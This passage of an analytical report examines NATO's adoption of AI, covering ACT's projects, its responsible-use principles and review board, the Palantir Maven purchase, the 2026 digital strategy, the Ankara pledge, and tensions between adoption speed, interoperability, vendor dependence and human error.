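The command also has AI CLAIRE, which searches NATO's standards and doctrine by meaning instead of exact words. In *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026), ACT describes an AI model, developed at the command, that helps Ukraine analyse Russian forces.

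*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* covers most of these projects but never names the agenda. The table separates the links to the agenda that NATO has stated from those that an outsider has to infer.

| Project | Link to the agenda | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain command concept | Stated | ACT calls its implementation part of the agenda |
| Data Exploitation Programme | Stated | ACT writes that the agenda established it |
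| Next Generation Targeting | Inferred | It supports multi-domain operations, which ACT develops partly through the agenda |
| Intelligence upgrade | Inferred | ACT names cognitive superiority as the purpose |
| Political-military decision aid | Inferred | Its aims resemble cognitive superiority, but it began in 2019 |
| Information environment assessment | Inferred | It helps NATO understand its surroundings |
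| AI FELIX, AIDA and AI CLAIRE | Inferred | They make NATO's data easier to use |

### Principles and the review board

NATO's safeguards for AI also come from outside the agenda. With its first AI strategy in 2021, NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles set no numerical limits. For example, they require AI FELIX to be reliable but do not specify how many documents it may mislabel.

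NATO revised the strategy in 2024. According to ACT, the new version emphasises good data, rigorous testing and protection against hostile uses of AI, and calls for faster development of practical uses. In May 2024 slides on "responsible AI adoption", NATO urged its organisations to improve data quality and to "demand" that staff bring AI into the briefings that support decisions.

The Data and AI Review Board oversees the responsible use of data and AI across the Alliance and supports the revised strategy. ACT co-chairs it with NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, hybrid and cyber. ACT does not say whether the board can require a test, delay a project or stop one. The board is unlikely to have binding power over members' own systems, since NATO cannot compel members to buy equipment. It could more plausibly have such power over NATO's own tools, but ACT has a conflict of interest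 there because it develops many of those tools and co-chairs the board.

Next Generation Targeting shows why the board's powers matter. ACT promises explainability, traceability, reliability and "meaningful human control", and describes human judgment as the final authority. It also expects the system to let smaller staffs track and validate more targets. Each officer would then have less time to question a recommendation, unless the software makes each check much easier. ACT's public descriptions of the project do not mention a review by the board.

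## Pressure for faster adoption, 2025 to 2026

Choosing a supplier for ACT's software for monitoring public debate took years, but ACO bought an entire command platform much faster. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, brings a headquarters' data together and lets staff analyse it with AI. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, which SHAPE said was six months after NATO outlined the requirement.

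### What Maven does

In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, a set of slides, Gustave, SHAPE's chief data officer, explains that members, NATO headquarters and open sources supply the data. The software arranges this data into a model of how ACO operates. For example, a battalion mentioned in a report and the same battalion on a map can become a single object. Staff use applications built on the model, including a shared picture of the situation and tools for targeting. What each user can see depends on their identity and the data's classification. Gustave writes that NATO can build custom applications "in weeks and days, not years".

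Gustave describes two uses of AI. Analysts were taking too long to read intelligence reports and compile an enemy order of battle, which lists an opponent's units and how they relate. In Maven, a language tool picks out people, places and things from the reports and suggests links between them. ACO also wants to know whether it still has the forces to carry out its plans as force readiness changes. AI helps clean inconsistent data from 32 countries, which officers can then query through a language model. Gustave gives no error rates for either task, which matters because a wrong link could spread to every application that uses the same model.

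Maven reached initial operating capability, the first stage of official service, in 2026, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. That was at least nine months after the contract, so bringing it into service took longer than buying it. By 30 November everyone in ACO could use it, and NATO expected to extend it to the whole organisation. The Times reported in July that NATO was using Maven to track Russian forces, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

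Access is a weak measure of use, however. Colonel Arnel David, the director of Task Force Maven, told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system, but that a "frozen middle" of officers at his own level resists it and would rather stick with PowerPoint. He did not say how many people use Maven regularly.

The agenda seems to have had little to do with the purchase of Maven. Gustave and David do not mention it in these accounts, and its yearly plans direct ACT's staff, whereas Maven met an ACO requirement. Maven serves the agenda's aims of cognitive superiority and cross-domain command, but almost any good headquarters software would do the same.

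### The 24-month limit

Three months after the Maven contract, NATO's leaders agreed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague. The plan sets a general limit of 24 months for NATO to adopt new technology products. The leaders also pledged to invest 5% of GDP in defence, and NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* presents innovation as an important part of that pledge. If adoption stayed slow, much of the new money would go to equipment that members already knew how to buy.

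Maven's six months fit easily within the limit, but a requirement could spend almost four years in the Defence Planning Process, which is too long. NATO therefore has to rely mostly on routes outside the planning cycle, such as buying commercial products. The limit allows exceptions, and members still decide what they buy, so it is more useful as a standard for NATO's own projects. ACT's decision aid for the Council was planned to take six years from approved requirement to full capability, which would have exceeded the limit by about four years.

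### The Alliance Digital Strategy

In January 2026 the *Alliance Digital Strategy* gave the agenda a formal place in NATO's digital work. The strategy is NATO's senior document for digital governance and is meant to advance the agenda. It requires the Digital Policy Committee to regularly inform and consult the Military Committee so that its implementation stays aligned with the agenda. This is probably the clearest public instruction to a body outside ACT to take account of the agenda, but it requires only consultation and gives ACT no veto over digital projects. NATO does not state whether the strategy or the agenda prevails if they conflict.

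NATO still intends to "fully enable" multi-domain operations by 2030. It has added a target of increasing its advantage in conducting them by 2035, the year by which members promised to raise their defence investment. The strategy does not define "fully enable", so NATO could declare success in 2030 on almost any reasonable reading of the phrase.

Several provisions concern AI directly:

- NATO's digital services must promote and accelerate the wide use of AI, "with consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use.
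- Units in the field should have AI models that run close to where they fight, to improve their awareness and let them act more independently in contested conditions.
- A separate information domain for warfighting should combine data from sensors and pass it to weapons, with predictive analytics to help commanders decide. Its purpose is to make the cross-domain command concept work in practice.
- Training should teach staff to work responsibly with AI-enabled systems.

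The wording of the first provision favours speed. Accelerating AI is an instruction, while the principles are something to consider.

NATO's own bodies must "strive" to achieve the strategy's objectives. The strategy is advisory for member governments until they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation, when it becomes mandatory. A country could therefore buy an incompatible AI system in peacetime and face the requirement only when it wanted to connect. The risk of being refused a connection gives it a reason to buy compatible software from the start, but that risk is lowest in a crisis, when NATO would find it hard to turn away a brigade it needed for failing to meet a software standard.

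NATO's strategy lists five kinds of progress indicator: the percentage of missions supported by cloud services, gains in operational effectiveness from AI and automated decision aids, the effectiveness of interoperability measures, the integration of security and privacy controls, and participation in digital leadership programmes together with staff certification rates. The strategy gives no baseline for any of them. NATO may have baselines in its maturity model, a separate tool for assessing digital readiness, or in its implementation plans, where it intends to set out more detailed indicators.

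NATO can easily count missions and certificates, but the gains from AI are much harder to isolate. If a headquarters planned one operation in four days and the next in two, the difference might come from the software, a larger staff or an easier operation. NATO would need to run similar exercises with and without the AI to separate these causes.

### One project: AI in exercise design

ACT's AI in Audacious Training project brings together the agenda, ACT's selection board and ACO's software. A major NATO exercise needs a script of events that force the participants to make decisions, such as the sudden closure of a port. Staff write and organise hundreds of details by hand, and the project uses AI to draft storylines and events for them. This should also let planners prepare more variations, which would make exercises less predictable.

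NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) developed the idea, and its Adoption Board selected it as a Beacon Project. In January 2026 the Joint Warfare Centre took over the work while ACT's headquarters kept oversight, according to ACT's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026). The centre's exercise teams saw a demonstration of Maven that month and planned to use it to organise the data behind their scenarios. ACT scheduled a proof of concept for the July summit and a test of a first usable version during the exercise Steadfast Duel in October.

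The published accounts contain no measured results. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) claims in its undated fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence in Audacious Training* that AI is "dramatically reducing" the number of people needed to design and run exercises, but it gives no figures. If the fact sheet came out before October, ACT was claiming savings before it had tested a usable version. Useful first measurements would be the hours planners spent on a script before and after AI was introduced, and a blind comparison of the scripts' quality.

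The Joint Warfare Centre connects the project to the agenda. On 26 January, the centre launched a plan for 2026 to 2030. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO’s Joint Warfare Centre Launches Five-Year Campaign Plan* (2026) lists the capstone concept, the agenda and the Audacious Training initiative among the things the plan should align with. The plan's priorities include "advanced AI-enabled tools", and one of its five objectives is to carry ACT's concepts into ACO's work. The agenda may therefore have influenced what the centre chose to emphasise. But ACT does not mention the agenda in either account of the project, which could have gone ahead without the agenda, given a selection board to approve it and Maven to run it.

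### The Ankara pledge

At the Ankara summit on 8 July 2026, NATO leaders declared that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". The declaration sets no deadline or budget for either effort, names no responsible body, and does not mention the Warfare Development Agenda. Because it describes both efforts as already under way, it is unclear how much the leaders were promising beyond existing work.

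A warfighting cloud would let allied forces store, process and share operational data through connected computing centres. In comments reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications, a policy adviser named Anderson said NATO had moved its unclassified work to the cloud but was still moving the restricted and secret levels. Another difficulty was connecting 33 separate entities, the 32 members and NATO itself, so that each country controlled its own data but others could use what they needed. The account is undated, so it cannot be used to judge progress since Ankara.

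On 18 November NATO (2026) released its first Alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks, including 5G, 6G and satellite links. NATO expects these networks to improve AI-based command, and a shared cloud would also need them. However, the strategy may have been in preparation long before the summit.

Nine days later Poland signed a contract for Maven to support military decision-making (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The Polish version is called Saturn. According to the defence minister, the contract runs for five years and costs about $300 million (Großwald, 2026, *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System*). Poland will have the same platform as ACO, which should make it easier to exchange data if both sides allow it.

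"Powerful AI models" is harder to define. Gustave lists Mistral Small, from France, and Meta's Llama, from the United States, as the language models deployed in Maven. Their developers publish the models' weights, so NATO can run them on its own servers, but both are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. If the leaders meant models of that class, NATO would have to bring much more capable systems onto its classified networks.

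### Speed and coherence

At the December 2025 conference of NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), Admiral Vandier argued that NATO must shorten several loops together: the combat loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting; the procurement loop; the loop of inventing, testing, adopting and adapting; and NATO's own decision-making. According to ACT, he told delegates to start with the outcomes countries need and work back to the fastest viable route. Working back from outcomes resembles the capstone concept's "pull", but with less emphasis on 2040.

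He also disputes NATO's reputation for slowness. In an interview with Defense One (2026), he cited a 2024 exercise in Portugal in which members fielded more than 70 autonomous systems in just under three weeks. A later edition included more than 276. These figures show that members can bring such systems to an exercise quickly, but not how many any force later bought and used.

*Building Operational Advantage* (2026), published by NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) a week before the Ankara summit, warns that rapid adoption can fragment the Alliance if systems are not interoperable, and that interoperability can lead to stagnation if the Alliance does not adapt quickly. ACT's answer is the Task Force X series, in which members test commercial drones and sensors alongside existing forces, connect them through shared data systems and expand what works. The series began in the Baltic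 Sea and has spread to the Arctic and the central Mediterranean.

Outside analysts give ACT's warning some support. HCSS's *Securing the Digital Backbone* (2025) says members neglect interoperability in favour of national preferences, which leads to fragmented investment and isolated systems. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes unmanaged divergence between NATO's and the EU's approaches as a greater concern than competition between them. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* describes Ukraine's networks of cheap sensors and software as attractive for Europe, but says a European combat cloud requires an integrated digital architecture.

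In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *One more challenge to EU unity?*, Finabel, a European organisation for army cooperation, argues that current frameworks connect systems but overlook how those systems reach decisions. Common data formats would not solve this, because many military decision aids follow fixed rules that can differ between countries. If one country's software ranked incoming drones by distance and its neighbour's ranked them by speed, both could receive identical data and still recommend different targets. Two batteries might then fire at one drone while neither fires at another. Members would have to compare the rules as well as the data, which would take time that advocates of faster adoption want to save.

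In practice, the disagreement is over whether NATO should buy systems quickly and connect them afterwards, or agree on standards first. Maven is good evidence for buying quickly, but ACO was buying for its own headquarters, under one commander. If thirty-two governments each bought quickly, they might not choose the same product or compatible ones.

### Rules on sharing

Faster procurement does little to change the rules on who may see which information. In May 2026 Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, called for policies on sharing AI-generated intelligence among members. Members were sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, according to *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026).

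This could affect SINBAD, an ACT Beacon Project that uses commercial satellite monitoring and AI to detect changes in military activity. If software flags new vehicles at a base within minutes but staff need a special exception to send the result to another member, how soon that member can respond depends on how quickly the exception is granted. The advocates of coherence have the better case on this point, since common rules would also make the whole process faster. Writing those rules may still be slow, because governments have good reasons to protect their intelligence.

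### Dependence and uneven adoption

Buying the same American product may be the quickest way for allies to make their systems compatible. Vandier told POLITICO that Europe had no viable alternative to Palantir's technology, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa* that Poland has bought Maven but the German armed forces are doing without it. Palantir has assured Europeans that neither the company nor the US government can switch off NATO's system. The company has an interest in saying so, and even if the assurance is true, the system still needs updates and technical support.

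The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) describes AI adoption among European members as uneven. It wants them to be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without relying on the United States, and recommends building an entire European AI ecosystem. HCSS found that many European members lacked basic equipment for AI, namely secure cloud infrastructure and enough computing capacity. A country without either can make little use of a powerful model, regardless of who built it.

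The United States and European governments also disagree about how much speed matters. ICDS cites a US presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI, and a Pentagon strategy with similar aims. It says European governments put more weight on safety, transparency and accountability, and do not regard speed as an end in itself. They had assumed that AI weapons bought from the United States would comply with the principles NATO agreed in 2021. If that assumption is wrong, members could have technically compatible systems and still disagree about when they may use them.

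A European ecosystem would reduce the dependence, but it would take years to build and could leave NATO with two sets of systems to connect. The digital strategy is meant to reduce reliance on single vendors through common standards. That is a reasonable compromise if the standards let a member replace Maven without losing its connection to ACO, but no public test has shown that they do.

### Human error under time pressure

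Vandier's loops cover both how fast NATO adopts a tool and how fast commanders make decisions once they have it. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) raises concerns about the speed of decisions. She identifies people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. People fall for phishing, are prone to bias, and may lose skills as they delegate more tasks to machines. Short deadlines make it harder to think clearly, and poor data can leave a commander more confused than before. As systems become more complex, staff may also struggle to tell an ordinary fault from an enemy attack.

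Kunertova's findings come from documents, interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios, so they are expert judgement and do not measure how often officers make such mistakes. They still complicate Colonel David's complaint about the frozen middle. She recommends more training in AI, but also that NATO keep rehearsed backup systems for passing information. Officers who can still run a headquarters without Maven would be valuable if it failed.

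She also recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate command authority for situations when time is very short. This would ease the pressure on commanders. It would also require the Council's members to decide by consensus, before a crisis, which decisions they are willing to give up.
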